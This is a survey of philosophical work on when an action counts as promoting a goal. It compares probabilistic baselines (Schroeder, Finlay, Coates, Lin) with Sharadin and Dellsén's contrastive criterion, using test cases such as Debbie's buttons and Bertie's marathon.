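# When an action counts as promoting a goal: the formal criteria

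## What promotion is and what a definition of it must do

An action promotes a goal when it advances that goal, whether or not the agent then achieves it. Philosophers use this relation mainly in theories of practical reasons, to connect what people want with what they have reason to do. For a long time, few tried to define it. The earliest probabilistic definitions known to Behrends and DiPaolo (*Probabilistic promotion revisited*, 2016) are Stephen Finlay's from 2006 and Mark Schroeder's from 2007. A small literature of counterexamples and rival definitions has followed. Most contributors write about desires or ends rather than goals, but the difference seldom affects the arguments.

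Whether an action promotes a goal depends on both what the action does and what the agent wants. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin gives the example of putting up an umbrella in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. If someone wants to stay dry, putting up a sound umbrella promotes that goal, but putting up one full of holes does not. If he wants to get wet, putting up a sound umbrella promotes none of his goals and sets back his goal of getting wet. Sharadin says the action "dispromotes" that goal. He avoids "frustrates" because it suggests that the action puts the goal out of reach altogether.

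### Achieving, intending, choosing the best

Promoting a goal differs from achieving it. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, describe a person who wants $100 and can buy one of the 100 tickets in a fair lottery with a $100 prize. Suppose a ticket raises her chance of getting the money from .002 to .01. Buying it promotes her goal even though she will probably lose. Behrends and DiPaolo accept that promotion does not entail satisfaction, but in a footnote to their 2016 paper they wonder, without pursuing the idea, whether an action can promote a desire that the agent never satisfies. If it cannot, nobody could know at the time of purchase whether buying a ticket promotes anything.

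Whether an action promotes a goal is also separate from what the agent intends. A man who puts up a leaky umbrella to keep dry still gets wet, while a man who puts up a sound one to show off the pattern stays dry without trying to. Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, make the same point with a woman choosing between buttons. An extra reason to press one of them might give her a more specific intention, but it has no bearing on whether pressing the button promotes her desire. The agent's beliefs can matter, depending on how one reads the probabilities. Sharadin and Dellsén allow them to be either objective chances or an agent's own degrees of confidence. A definition that uses objective chances settles what in fact promotes what, while one that uses degrees of confidence settles only what promotes what in that agent's opinion. On the second reading,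 putting up the leaky umbrella promotes staying dry in the opinion of an owner who has not noticed the holes.

An action can also promote a goal without being the best way to pursue it. In Sharadin and Dellsén's example, Bertie wants to finish a marathon. His chance of finishing is .95 if he trains regularly, .2 if he trains sporadically, and .001 if he does not train. Regular training best promotes his goal, and he has most reason to do it. But he has some reason to train sporadically, because that would also help.

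### Why the definition matters

Promotionalism holds that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if, and because, doing it promotes one of her goals. Promotion is therefore both sufficient and necessary for an instrumental reason, and it also explains why the agent has that reason. For example, a man in the rain has a reason to put up his umbrella because doing so promotes his staying dry. Sharadin thinks almost everyone accepts promotionalism about instrumental reasons. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume go further and hold that all reasons for action are instrumental, but one can accept promotionalism without accepting that.

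Given promotionalism, the definition of promotion determines which instrumental reasons exist. Behrends and DiPaolo (2011) point out that the easier it is to promote a desire, the more such reasons we have. Luke Elson's *Probabilistic promotion and ability* (2019) gives a generous definition, on which an action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome likelier than something else the agent could have done would have. Every option then promotes the goal except those that leave it least likely, and Elson accepts that this makes reasons "cheap". The definition also matters for Nick Bostrom's claim that a superintelligent system would have reason to acquire resources almost whatever its goals, since the claim holds only if acquiring resources promotes almost any goal.

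Promotionalism also affects how philosophers argue about definitions of promotion. They can ask directly whether an action promotes a goal, or they can infer the answer from whether the agent has a reason to do it. This inference can fail because the agent may have that reason on account of a different goal. DiPaolo and Behrends raise this objection against Sharadin in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*.

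### Probabilities, worlds and baselines

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Write pr(G | A φs) for the probability that an agent A achieves goal G given that A does φ, where φ stands for any action. Every probabilistic criterion that Sharadin considers then has the same form:

A's φ-ing promotes G if and only if pr(G | A φs) > B.

B is the baseline, the probability of success in whatever situation we compare the action with. In the lottery, .01 exceeds a baseline of .002, so buying the ticket promotes the goal. If the umbrella's owner is already under a canopy and the baseline is his doing nothing, putting the umbrella up does not promote staying dry, because he would have stayed dry anyway. Philosophers have proposed several baselines and found counterexamples to each. Behrends and DiPaolo call the choice among them the Baseline Question. They add an Interpretation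 Question, which asks whether the probability is objective chance, a person's confidence, or the support the evidence gives.

The other main tool is the possible world, a complete way things could be. Some worlds fit a goal better than others. *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)* (Sharadin 2014) gives the example of Julie, who wants six bars of chocolate. A world where she has four fits her goal better than a world where she has three. The notation w₁ ≿ w₂ means that world w₁ fits the goal at least as well as world w₂. World w₁ is strictly better than w₂ when w₁ ≿ w₂ but not w₂ ≿ w₁, and the two are equal when w₁ ≿ w₂ and w₂ ≿ w₁. Two worlds in which Julie has her six bars are equal for her goal even if a Democrat wins the White House in one and a Republican in the other.

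Two worlds are incomparable when neither w₁ ≿ w₂ nor w₂ ≿ w₁ holds. In Sharadin's example, you are Treasury Secretary in two worlds, married to the President in one and engaged to the President in the other. The question of which world is more like the actual one seems to have no answer, and Sharadin thinks it is a bad question. Fit-based criteria, on which an action promotes a goal by bringing about a world that fits the goal better, can therefore fail to rank some pairs of worlds.

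### Five tests

A definition has to match our judgements about clear cases. Most of the arguments in this literature rely on five kinds of case, though philosophers disagree about how clear some of them are.

**Guaranteed success.** Making success certain looks like promotion if anything does. Behrends and DiPaolo's example is Debbie, who has three buttons in front of her. Pressing A or B guarantees that she gets what she wants, and pressing C guarantees that she does not. She presses A; had she not, she would have pressed B. In their view pressing A promotes her desire, since doing something that results in the satisfaction of a desire is enough to promote it. Sharadin turned the case into a formal constraint. Let A and B be actions that each have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, let D be the state in which the agent's desire is satisfied, and suppose that

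pr(B | not-A) = 1, pr(D | A) = 1 and pr(D | B) = 1.

Any acceptable definition, he argues, must imply that doing A promotes D. But if she does not do A she does B, so pr(D | not-A) is also 1, and therefore

pr(D) = pr(D | A) × pr(A) + pr(D | not-A) × pr(not-A) = pr(A) + pr(not-A) = 1.

Success was already certain before Debbie moved, and nothing she did could make it likelier.

Several philosophers reject this test. According to Sharadin and Dellsén, Eden Lin denies in *Simple Probabilistic Promotion* (2018) that Debbie promotes her desire. The blog post *Against the "Sufficiency Principle" of Agential Promotion* (2015), which discusses Lin's work, uses another of Behrends and DiPaolo's cases. Julie can press a button that will satisfy her desire, but she doesn't know that a man called Black will make sure it is satisfied if she does nothing. The post argues that any real reason has some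 weight, and so could outweigh some weaker consideration on the other side. Julie's supposed reason to press could not outweigh anything, because the slightest drawback to pressing would make it better to leave the job to Black. The post concludes that she has no reason to press, so pressing does not promote her desire in any sense that bears on reasons.

A reader of the post objected that someone with two working buttons has a reason to press each, even if a tiny drawback to one would make her choose the other. The blogger replied that she has a single reason, to press one or the other rather than neither. For Julie, the corresponding reason would be a reason to press or not to press, which is empty because she will do one or the other regardless.

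Fischer (2017), in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, reaches the same verdict from the idea that an action gives us a reason only if it makes a difference to the satisfaction of our desires. He imagines that a letter is waiting in his post box and that his wife will bring it in later if he does not. Fetching it himself changes how the letter reaches him but not whether he reads it today, which is all he wants. Fischer also distrusts the opposing intuition. In everyday life, causing an outcome and raising its probability nearly always go together, so we cannot rely on our ordinary judgements to tell which of the two matters in an artificial case where one occurs without the other.

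Behrends and DiPaolo defend the test by pointing out that Black plays no part in what happens when Julie presses the button. They find it implausible that his mere presence could keep her action from counting as promotion. They also argue that Debbie must have some reason to press A because she has more reason to press A than to press C. That inference is shaky, since she would also have more reason to press A than C if she had no reason to press A and a reason against pressing C. The no-weight argument seems strong for Julie, who cannot fail whatever she does, but it is weaker for Debbie, who has a losing button available even though she was never going to press it.

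**Second-best actions.** A definition should allow Bertie's sporadic training to promote his goal even though regular training would promote it more. Lin's definition does not always allow this, because it compares the chance of success after the action with the chance just before. If Bertie was very likely to train regularly, starting a sporadic programme lowers his chance. Sharadin and Dellsén take this as a counterexample. They report that Lin sees the problem and accepts this result.

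Some actions promote a goal more than others. Someone who wants chocolate does better with a bar than with one of a million tickets in a lottery for a bar, and Sharadin and Dellsén want a definition that can capture this difference. One simple measure is how much an action raises the probability of success. In one example, buying a $100 lottery ticket raises it by .008, while a gift of $100 would raise it by .998. A bare ranking of worlds can't provide such figures because it records only which world fits the goal better, not by how much. The demand for degrees rests partly on the assumption that the strength of an instrumental reason depends on how far the action promotes the goal. Schroeder rejects that assumption, but someone who agrees with him could still want to say that the bar promotes the goal more than the ticket does.

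**Steps that only prepare.** Many useful actions don't make the world any more like one in which the goal is achieved. Sharadin wants to go to the State Fair, can get there only by car, and has an empty tank. Filling the tank promotes his goal, even though he is still at home afterward. Probabilistic criteria count this as promotion because a full tank makes him more likely to get there. This is the least contested of the five tests. Sharadin accepts it even though it counts against using only fit, the idea he introduces in the same paper.

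**Goals out of reach.** Suppose a woman wants to live forever and, as Sharadin assumes, the probability of satisfying that desire is 0. A pill that adds a thousand years to her life leaves the probability at 0, yet Sharadin judges that taking it promotes her desire. Any definition should at least address such cases, but philosophers dispute whether they involve promotion. DiPaolo and Behrends object that people with unreachable desires are likely to have nearby desires that they can satisfy, and these may provide the reason to act. The woman presumably also wants to live longer than she otherwise would, and that desire alone could explain her reason to take the pill. In *Checking the Neighborhood*, Sharadin replies that her reason for having the nearby desire also needs explaining, and that the best explanation is that having it promotes the desire she cannot satisfy.

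## Raising the probability of success above a baseline

Mark Schroeder, Stephen Finlay, D. Justin Coates and Eden Lin all hold that an action promotes a goal by making success more probable. They disagree about what it has to be more probable than. In the formulas below, pr(G | φ) is short for pr(G | A φs). Schroeder's baseline is the agent's doing nothing at all:

φ-ing promotes G if and only if pr(G | φ) > pr(G | she does nothing).

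Finlay's baseline is the agent's not performing the action in question, whatever she would do in its place:

φ-ing promotes G if and only if pr(G | φ) > pr(G | not-φ).

Coates (2014), in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion*, doesn't compare the action with any alternative. His baseline is how likely the goal was before the agent acted, or more exactly its "antecedent intrinsic likelihood". Without the word "intrinsic", which he needs for some awkward cases, his criterion is:

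φ-ing promotes G if and only if pr(G | φ) > pr(G).

Lin, in *Simple Probabilistic Promotion*, also looks back to the time before the action, but he adds that the action must cause the rise. Sharadin and Dellsén state his view with a time t₁ before the action and a time t₂ after it:

φ-ing promotes G if and only if φ-ing causes pr(G) to be higher at t₂ than it was at t₁.

In everyday cases the four criteria agree. Take the woman who has a .01 chance of getting $100 if she buys a lottery ticket and a .002 chance if she does nothing, and suppose she is equally likely to do either. Schroeder's and Finlay's baselines are both .002. Coates and Lin use the probability before she acts, which is .006, halfway between the two figures, so her .01 chance with the ticket is higher than every baseline.

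Lin's causal condition addresses a gap in the bare inequalities. Suppose a football fan wears her team's scarf only on the day after a win. A win yesterday is more probable given that she is wearing the scarf today than given that she isn't, but putting it on does nothing to promote the win she hopes for. In *Probabilistic promotion revisited*, Behrends and DiPaolo object on similar grounds to writing the criteria as inequalities between conditional probabilities. An action that promotes a goal makes success likelier, and an inequality doesn't express that the action is responsible for the difference. They prefer to state Finlay's view in words, as the claim that the action makes the outcome likelier than it would have been otherwise. The inequalities are still the easiest way to work through the cases, provided one takes them to mean that the action makes the difference in probability.

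Lin's version probably also needs to require that the goal already exist at t₁, as Sharadin and Dellsén suggest in a note. Suppose a man doesn't want a fig biscuit now but will want one in six days, unless somebody tells him before then that he has a serious allergy to figs. On the seventh day he will get a biscuit whatever happens. If he locks himself in a room where nobody can tell him, he makes it more likely that he will have a desire for a biscuit and satisfy it. But locking the door affects which desires he will have and doesn't promote any he already has.

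### When the best thing to do is nothing

Schroeder's wording leaves some room for interpretation. *Probabilistic promotion and ability* quotes him as setting the baseline at the agent's "doing nothing—conditional on the status quo". David Sobel takes the status quo to be the goal's current probability, which would bring Schroeder's view close to Lin's. Most critics have taken "doing nothing" literally.

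Daan Evers raised two objections to the literal reading in 2009. First, it isn't clear what counts as doing nothing, since we could also describe the same stillness as standing firm or being patient. Elson doesn't find this decisive, because our reasons may be just as imprecise. The second, more serious objection is that on this reading nobody could ever promote a goal by doing nothing.

Behrends and DiPaolo illustrate this second objection with a man called Austin, who wants something to be the case later on. Black, who stood ready to help Julie, has arranged things so that Austin will get what he wants if he does nothing in the meantime, and will not get it if he does anything else. Austin plainly has a reason to do nothing. On Schroeder's criterion, though, doing nothing would promote his goal only if

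pr(G | he does nothing) > pr(G | he does nothing),

and no number is greater than itself. Elson has a version with money. You will receive £1000 if you do nothing for ten minutes, and you will lose it if you do anything. It's hard to deny that the offer gives you a reason to do nothing.

Schroeder's defenders could use the vagueness that Evers pointed out to argue that sitting still for £1000 is a positive act of restraint, and so differs from doing nothing. But then the baseline would have to be the probability of getting the money if you did nothing without sitting still, and it's unclear what that would be. Reclassifying more kinds of inactivity as actions would also leave fewer ways of doing nothing to compare actions with.

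An action must exceed the baseline to promote a goal, so an action that only reaches the baseline promotes nothing, however good the baseline is. Elson calls this the problem of the "sticky baseline". He thinks most objections in this literature rely on a case where the baseline is already as good as things can get.

### Finlay's criterion and the three buttons

Finlay has no trouble with Austin. If Austin does anything other than nothing he fails, so doing nothing raises his chance from 0 to 1. The trouble comes from Debbie and her three buttons. She presses A, and would otherwise have pressed B, which works equally well. Her chance of success if she doesn't press A is therefore

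pr(G | not-A) = pr(G | B) × pr(B | not-A) + pr(G | C) × pr(C | not-A) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

If she does press A, her chance is also 1. Pressing A doesn't raise it, so on Finlay's criterion she doesn't promote her goal, even though pressing A achieves it.

As Sharadin and Dellsén note, the case works only if we take "she would have pressed B" to mean that the probability of her pressing B, given that she doesn't press A, is 1. Suppose it is .9, with a .1 chance that she would press C. Then pr(G | not-A) is .9, and pressing A promotes her goal after all. The buttons work as before, and the only difference is that Debbie is slightly more likely to press C by mistake, which she doesn't in fact do.

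In Elson's version of the case, doing nothing would also leave Debbie without what she wants. Schroeder's criterion then implies, as Behrends and DiPaolo want, that pressing A promotes her goal, because it raises her chance of success from 0 to 1. Julie's case is still a problem for the criterion. She has one button, and a helper will step in if she doesn't press it. She would succeed even if she did nothing, so pressing the button doesn't raise her chance of success.

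One way to rescue Finlay's account is to redescribe what Debbie does. If her action is "pressing A or B", then not performing it means pressing C or pressing nothing, and her action raises the chance of success from 0 to 1. Behrends and DiPaolo reply that we need some ground for treating an action as a disjunction, as doing one thing or another. The two grounds they can think of are that Debbie intends only to press one button or the other, and that she takes her reasons for pressing A and for pressing B to be equally weighty. Neither has to be true of her, since we can suppose that she sees more reason to press A and intends to press that one in particular.

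The reply seems right about what Debbie does, but the redescription identifies what is odd about her case. Her success depends on pressing one of the two good buttons, but not on whether she presses A or B. Finlay's criterion reflects only that the choice between A and B makes no difference, because she would have pressed B if she hadn't pressed A.

### Looking only at what actually happens

Coates thinks Finlay and Schroeder both make the mistake of comparing what the agent does with something that didn't happen. He draws on Harry Frankfurt's cases about moral responsibility, in which a man does something of his own accord while a bystander stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Many philosophers conclude that the man is responsible because the bystander never intervened, even though the man could not have done otherwise. Coates admits that this conclusion is controversial, but he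 wants to treat promotion the same way, by looking at the actual course of events and asking whether success was more likely after the agent acted than before.

His first example is his own desire to finish a book. He says that working on the manuscript for at least eight hours a day promotes that desire because the book is much less likely to get finished without those hours. This compares working with not working, which is what he criticises Finlay for doing. The slip is small, but the probability of success before an action is very hard to separate from the alternatives to that action.

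Sharadin's proof that Debbie's success is certain before she moves shows why. Her probability of success before she moves is the average of her chances with and without pressing A, weighted by how likely she is to press it. Both chances are 1, so pressing A cannot raise the average. Without the word "intrinsic", Coates's criterion fails along with Finlay's.

The chance of success before the agent acts is a weighted average of pr(G | φ) and pr(G | not-φ), with weights set by how likely the agent is to act. If the agent is neither certain to act nor certain not to, pr(G | φ) is greater than this average exactly when it is greater than pr(G | not-φ), so Finlay's inequality and the simple form of Coates's hold in the same cases. Comparing the chance of success with what it was beforehand therefore takes alternatives into account, because the earlier chance includes a forecast of what the agent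 will do.

Coates has two replies. For Debbie, he points out that she could have pressed C, however improbable that was, or that the world could have ended before she pressed anything. Nothing entailed that she would get what she wanted, so he concludes that the likelihood beforehand must have been less than 1. This reply helps only if those possibilities had a probability above zero. In Sharadin's version their probability is zero, although Debbie may still have been able to press C.

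For Julie, Coates needs something stronger, intrinsic likelihood, because her helper will step in whenever she doesn't press the button. He imagines someone rolling a fair six-sided die, with God making sure that it keeps rolling until it comes up 3. We can be certain of a 3, but Coates says its intrinsic probability is still about .166, because that depends only on the intrinsic properties of the event, and God's interference isn't one of them. He treats Julie's helper in the same way. Without the helper, it is not certain that Julie will get what she wants, since she may not care enough to press the button, or she may think the desire a bad one and refrain. Pressing the button raises the intrinsic probability to 1, and so promotes her goal.

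Sharadin gives two answers. The first is that an outcome's intrinsic probability, which he defines as its probability given all and only its intrinsic properties, can be 1. A die with the right shape and weight could be certain to come up 3 without any help from God. Similarly, the desire to have at least one desire is certain to be satisfied. Sharadin thinks Coates can accept this example and say that nothing promotes such a desire, since having it is enough to satisfy it. The second answer, which he considers more serious, is that Coates cannot explain how we promote goals whose intrinsic probability is 0.

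It is also unclear what counts as intrinsic. Coates seems to count a desire's strength as intrinsic. But Sharadin notes that, on one standard view, that strength consists in what the desire would move the agent to do in various circumstances. If some facts about what would happen count as intrinsic, Coates needs a principle for excluding the fact that Julie's helper would step in. DiPaolo and Behrends also find the notion unclear.

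The die suggests a further difficulty. Suppose you want a 3, God will make sure you get one, and you whistle while the die rolls. The probability of a 3 given that you whistle is 1, well above its intrinsic probability of .166, so whistling promotes your goal on Sharadin's statement of Coates's criterion. Coates could object that his own wording requires the action to "render" the outcome more likely, and that whistling doesn't do this. But pressing the button doesn't change Julie's overall chance of success either, which was already 1. The obvious difference is that pressing the button causes Julie to get what she wants. If that is why only Julie promotes her goal, then her action counts as promotion because of what it causes, and the rise in probability is irrelevant.

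### Can anyone promote a goal that is already certain?

Lin and Fischer, who reject the test of guaranteed success, accept that nothing promotes a goal already certain to be achieved.

According to Elson, Lin thinks the original description of Debbie leaves out an important detail, whether there was any probability that she would press C. If there was some, her chance of success was below 1 before she acted, and she promoted her goal by pressing A, which raised that chance to 1. If there was none, her success was already certain, and pressing A didn't promote her goal. Lin thinks both verdicts are correct. He rejects what he calls the Sufficiency Principle, that causing a goal's achievement is enough to promote it.

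Fischer supports this with a distinction from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. A runaway train is heading for someone stuck on the tracks. If you flip a switch, the train will go down an empty sidetrack, and if you don't, it will derail, with nobody hurt either way. Flipping the switch affects how the train ends up harmless, but not whether it does. Fischer argues that anyone who bases reasons on desires should care only about differences to the outcome, unless the agent also wants the outcome to come about in a particular way. The same goes for the letter that his wife will bring him if he leaves it.

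Fischer considers the objection that fetching the letter contributes more than leaving it in the box, because only fetching it causes him to read it. He answers that causing the outcome is just one feature of fetching the letter. Fetching it also takes him past the bathroom, down the stairs and perhaps into a conversation with a neighbour. All of these change how he comes to read the letter, but nobody thinks they give him a reason to fetch it if reading it is all he wants. Fischer sees nothing in a desire-based theory that makes causation an exception.

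An opponent can say that it is an exception because, unlike passing the bathroom, it connects the action with what he wants, so the comparison doesn't settle much. The argument in *Against the "Sufficiency Principle" of Agential Promotion* gives Fischer better support, because the slightest inconvenience would make it sensible to leave the letter to his wife.

In another of Elson's examples, Smith will die of old age before the end of the century unless you shoot him today. Elson finds it obvious that shooting Smith doesn't promote his being dead by the end of the century, though it does promote his dying today, or dying at your hand. Elson concedes that someone who thinks causing an outcome is enough to promote it will disagree, and describes this as a clash of intuitions. The opposing intuition may be tempting because we seldom want only that something happen at some time or other. Someone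 who wants Smith dead probably wants it soon, and shooting him does promote that.

Sharadin's formal constraint also has a problem, which Elson points out. It seems to imply that almost everything we do promotes necessary truths and facts about the past. For example, a woman wants 7 to be a prime number and will scratch either her left ear or her right. Either is possible, she is certain to do one if she doesn't do the other, and 7 is prime whichever she does. This case meets Sharadin's conditions, so his constraint implies that scratching her left ear promotes her goal. He could avoid this by requiring the action to cause the goal's achievement, but then his constraint would depend on the principle that Lin rejects and could hardly be a neutral test of Lin's view.

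So there is a good case for saying that we don't promote outcomes that would come about whatever we did. Fischer draws a broader conclusion from the example of a hiker whose only aim is to reach the summit today. She is certain to take one of four routes, each of which will get her there. Fischer is right that, given her aim, it doesn't matter which she takes, but it follows only that she has no reason to take one route rather than another. Her success is certain only because she is certain to walk, and she may still have a reason to take each route rather than stay in bed, which would keep her from the summit.

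The letter will reach Fischer even if he never leaves his chair, whereas Debbie, like the hiker, could have failed but wasn't going to. Elson makes this difference precise by considering everything an agent is able to do, including things she is certain not to do. He calls her "causally impotent" with respect to an outcome if the outcome is equally likely whichever of these things she does. Fischer is causally impotent with respect to reading his letter today, but Debbie can determine whether she gets what she wants.

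A simpler case, without button B, shows why this is a problem for Lin. Debbie can press only A, which works, or C, which doesn't. If p is the probability that she will press A, her chance of success beforehand is also p, and pressing A raises it by 1 − p. The rise is .9 if she had a .1 chance of pressing A, .01 if she had a .99 chance, and zero if she was certain to press it. So on Lin's criterion, an agent who is certain to press A doesn't promote her goal by pressing it, even though it is the only button that works.

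Promotionalism then implies that she has no instrumental reason to press A. Elson finds this perverse, because we can no longer explain why she was certain to press A by saying that she had a reason to and was certain to act on it. The same problem arises when success is uncertain. If Sarah is certain to press a button that gives her a .7 chance of what she wants, her chance is the same before and after she presses it, so pressing it doesn't promote her goal.

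Elson reports that Lin sees the problem but doubts that anyone ever has a probability of exactly 1 of doing the one thing that leads to success. Elson answers that the case is no more artificial than the version of the Debbie case in which she has no chance of pressing C, which Lin is willing to discuss. Under the formula, a similar problem also arises when p is only close to 1, as it will be for people who reliably pursue their goals. Anyone who measures promotion by the increase in the probability of success will have to say that such people hardly promote their goals at all.

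Finlay's criterion, at least in its verbal form, avoids this result. If Debbie had not pressed A, she would have pressed C or nothing and failed, so pressing A makes success more likely. (The formula doesn't give this answer, because pr(G | not-A) is undefined on the usual definition of conditional probability when not-A has probability 0.) Schroeder's criterion agrees with Finlay's verbal one if doing nothing would also lead to failure. One can therefore agree with Fischer about his letter without accepting what Lin's criterion implies about an agent who is certain to do the right thing.

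### The marathon

Sharadin and Dellsén are willing to set the dispute about certainty aside, because they think Lin's criterion goes wrong even when nothing is certain. Bertie's chance of finishing his marathon, to recall, is .95 with regular training, .2 with sporadic training and .001 with none. He is a conscientious man. The probability that he will start a regular programme is .88, that he will start a sporadic one .1, and that he will start none .02. His chance of finishing before he starts anything is therefore

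.88 × .95 + .1 × .2 + .02 × .001 = .836 + .02 + .00002 ≈ .856.

If Bertie starts to train regularly, his chance of finishing rises to .95, and he promotes his goal. If he starts to train sporadically, his chance falls to .2. Lin's criterion thus implies that sporadic training doesn't promote his goal and even sets it back far. Sharadin and Dellsén call this "a very awkward result". Sporadic training, after all, makes him two hundred times as likely to finish as no training at all.

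It's easy to construct more cases like this. The agent must be very unlikely to take a merely good option, but doesn't have to be especially likely to take an excellent one. If Bertie's chance of training sporadically stays at .1 and the rest is divided between regular training and none, then sporadic training dispromotes his goal, on Lin's criterion, whenever the probability of his training regularly is above about .19. This can happen even when he will probably not train at all.

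Sharadin and Dellsén aim the marathon at Lin, but Finlay has the same problem. If Bertie doesn't train sporadically he will almost certainly train regularly, and his chance of finishing is

(.88 × .95 + .02 × .001) ÷ .9 ≈ .929.

This is far above .2, so sporadic training doesn't promote his goal on Finlay's criterion either. Coates can avoid this result only if Bertie's conscientiousness makes no difference to the intrinsic likelihood of his finishing. But it seems that it should, since Coates lets Julie's possible lack of interest lower the intrinsic likelihood of her success. Schroeder's criterion gives the right answer if we take doing nothing to mean starting no training, because .2 is greater than .001.

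Elson has a similar case with a raffle. Rhys wants to win a bicycle, there are 500 tickets, and he can buy ten, one or none. Surely buying one ticket promotes his goal. On Lin's criterion, whether it does depends on what he was likely to do. Suppose he had a .9 chance of buying ten tickets and a .05 chance of each of the other options. His chance of winning was then about .018, and buying a single ticket reduces it to .002. If instead he had a .9 chance of buying none and a .05 chance of each of the others, his chance of winning was .0011, and buying a single ticket nearly doubles it. The ticket gives him one chance in 500 in either case. Elson thinks Rhys's likelihood of buying the ticket is irrelevant to whether he has a reason to buy it.

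Lin offers no way around such results, and Sharadin and Dellsén quote him as saying that accepting his view would amount to "biting a bullet". According to Elson, Lin argues that the cases need not be decisive, and that his criterion may be worth accepting despite them if we can build a convincing account of reasons around it.

Elson also sketches a defence that would make the result easier to accept. If an action dispromotes a goal by making success less likely than it was, we can say the agent has a reason against doing it. Sporadic training lowers Bertie's chance of finishing by about .656 and not training lowers it by about .855, so he has a stronger reason against not training. This still ranks the options correctly, with regular training best, sporadic training second and no training worst. Similarly, if Debbie was certain to succeed, she has no reason to press A but does have a reason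 against pressing C, which is enough to explain why she should press A and not C.

On this defence the ranking is always right, because subtracting the same earlier chance of success from every option leaves their order unchanged. That may satisfy someone who only wants to know what Bertie should do, but then the baseline is unnecessary. It was meant to separate actions that promote a goal from those that don't, and with Lin's baseline, the dividing line differs between people who have the same options. If Bertie had been lazy, with probabilities of .05 for regular training, .1 for sporadic training and .85 for none, his chance of finishing would have been about .07, and sporadic training would have promoted his goal. Elson rejects the defence on these grounds, and calls reasons that come and go with the agent's own inclinations "ephemeral".

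A defender of Lin could answer that starting to train sporadically is bad news about Bertie's marathon, since everyone expected him to train properly. That's true, and the fall from .856 to .2 measures how bad the news is. But Bertie is deciding what to do, not predicting whether he will finish, and a forecast that he will probably choose the best option gives him no reason to think that the second-best wouldn't help. Sharadin and Dellsén conclude that we should compare an action with a particular alternative, so training sporadically promotes Bertie's goal compared with not training, but not compared with training regularly.

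## Comparing an action with its alternatives

Sharadin and Dellsén don't look for a better baseline. They build the comparison into promotion itself, so that an action promotes a goal only as contrasted with some other action. Where φ and ψ are two actions, their contrastive criterion is:

φ-ing rather than ψ-ing promotes G if and only if pr(G | φ) > pr(G | ψ).

The chance of success given ψ does the work that the baseline did before, and it changes with the choice of ψ. For Debbie, buttons A and B each give a chance of 1 and button C gives a chance of 0, so the criterion has three things to say about her:

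- Pressing A rather than C promotes her goal, because 1 > 0.
- Pressing B rather than C promotes her goal, because 1 > 0.
- Pressing A rather than B does not promote her goal, because the two chances are equal.

For Bertie, whose chances of finishing the marathon are .95, .2 and .001, it gives these results:

- Sporadic training rather than no training promotes his goal, because .2 > .001.
- Regular training rather than no training promotes his goal, because .95 > .001.
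- Sporadic training rather than regular training does not promote his goal, because .2 < .95.

The comparison doesn't depend on how likely Bertie was to choose each programme, so his conscientiousness no longer counts against sporadic training. Austin, who gets what he wants only by doing nothing, isn't a problem either, because doing nothing rather than anything else promotes his goal.

Julie's case is harder for the contrastive criterion. She can press her button or leave it alone, and if she leaves it alone, her helper makes success certain. Her chance of success is 1 either way, so pressing rather than not pressing doesn't promote her goal. Unless Julie could also do something that would leave her without what she wants, the criterion fails the test of guaranteed success, and its verdict matches Lin and Fischer's.

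Sharadin and Dellsén also sketch a contrastive version of Lin's view, which compares how much each of two actions would raise the chance of success. They doubt that Lin would want it, since he meant to compare earlier and later times in a single course of events. It would also gain him little. Both increases start from the same earlier chance, so the action with the larger increase is the one that leaves success more probable.

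### Reasons for one thing rather than another

This account takes its structure from contrastivism about reasons. *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion* (Snedegar 2013) gives an example in which a friend's birthday is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a lemon cake. Contrastivism generalises from such cases, holding that a fact is always a reason for one thing out of a set of alternatives, and never simply a reason for something. The set needn't contain everything the agent could do, and it can divide the options coarsely (baking a chocolate cake or not baking one) or finely (German chocolate cake, chocolate mousse cake, lemon cake and so on).

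An opponent could say that the birthday is just a stronger reason for the chocolate cake than for the meatloaf. Snedegar thinks this gives "rather than" a special meaning only in this case, since elsewhere it means something like "and not".

Snedegar brings in promotion because contrastivism has a problem of its own. If reasons depend on the set of alternatives, something has to stop them from changing arbitrarily when the set changes. Suppose someone wants to get in shape, and the benefits of exertion are a reason to jog to a café rather than walk, and to walk rather than drive. They should also be a reason to jog rather than drive. Or suppose Bill's high blood pressure is a reason for him to order fish when the options are fish, pork and beef. It should remain one if the restaurant runs out of pork. If it is a reason against ordering beef, it should remain one when the waiter mentions that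 there is also a salad. Without constraints like these, an agent would have to start deliberating again whenever an option appeared or dropped out.

Snedegar derives the constraints by defining reasons in terms of how well actions promote an objective, such as a goal or a value. *Probabilistic promotion and ability* quotes the definitions from his 2017 book. A fact is a reason for an action out of a set of alternatives if it explains why the action promotes some objective better than every other alternative in the set does. It is a reason against the action if it explains why at least one alternative does better. An option that does better than both pork and beef still does better than beef when pork is removed from the set. If fish does better than beef, adding a salad to the set doesn't change that. "Promotes better than" is also transitive, so if jogging does better than walking and walking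 does better than driving, jogging does better than driving.

A review of *Contrastive Reasons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls Snedegar's view "moderate" because it bases contrastive reasons on facts about promotion that are not contrastive. Sharadin and Dellsén go further by making promotion contrastive too. They suggest that one action promotes a goal better than another exactly when doing the first rather than the second promotes it. If they are right, their criterion supplies the comparisons that Snedegar's theory needs.

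Promotionalism then makes instrumental reasons contrastive too. Debbie has a reason to press A rather than C but no reason to press A rather than B. Sharadin warns against leaving the alternative out of such claims. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This gives him a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison, but it does not establish the more alarming claim that he has a reason to cook and eat people. The contrastive reason is worrying only if he is likely to face that choice.

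### What plain claims leave out

People say that buying a ticket promotes winning the lottery without naming an alternative to buying one. On the contrastive account, such claims are shorthand, and listeners infer the missing contrast from the conversation. Sharadin and Dellsén appeal to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which tells speakers to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. In most conversations the obvious contrast with buying a ticket is not buying one, so nobody has to mention it. They think this also helps explain the disagreement over baselines, because Finlay's "not doing it" and Schroeder's "doing nothing" are both contrasts that speakers often have in mind.

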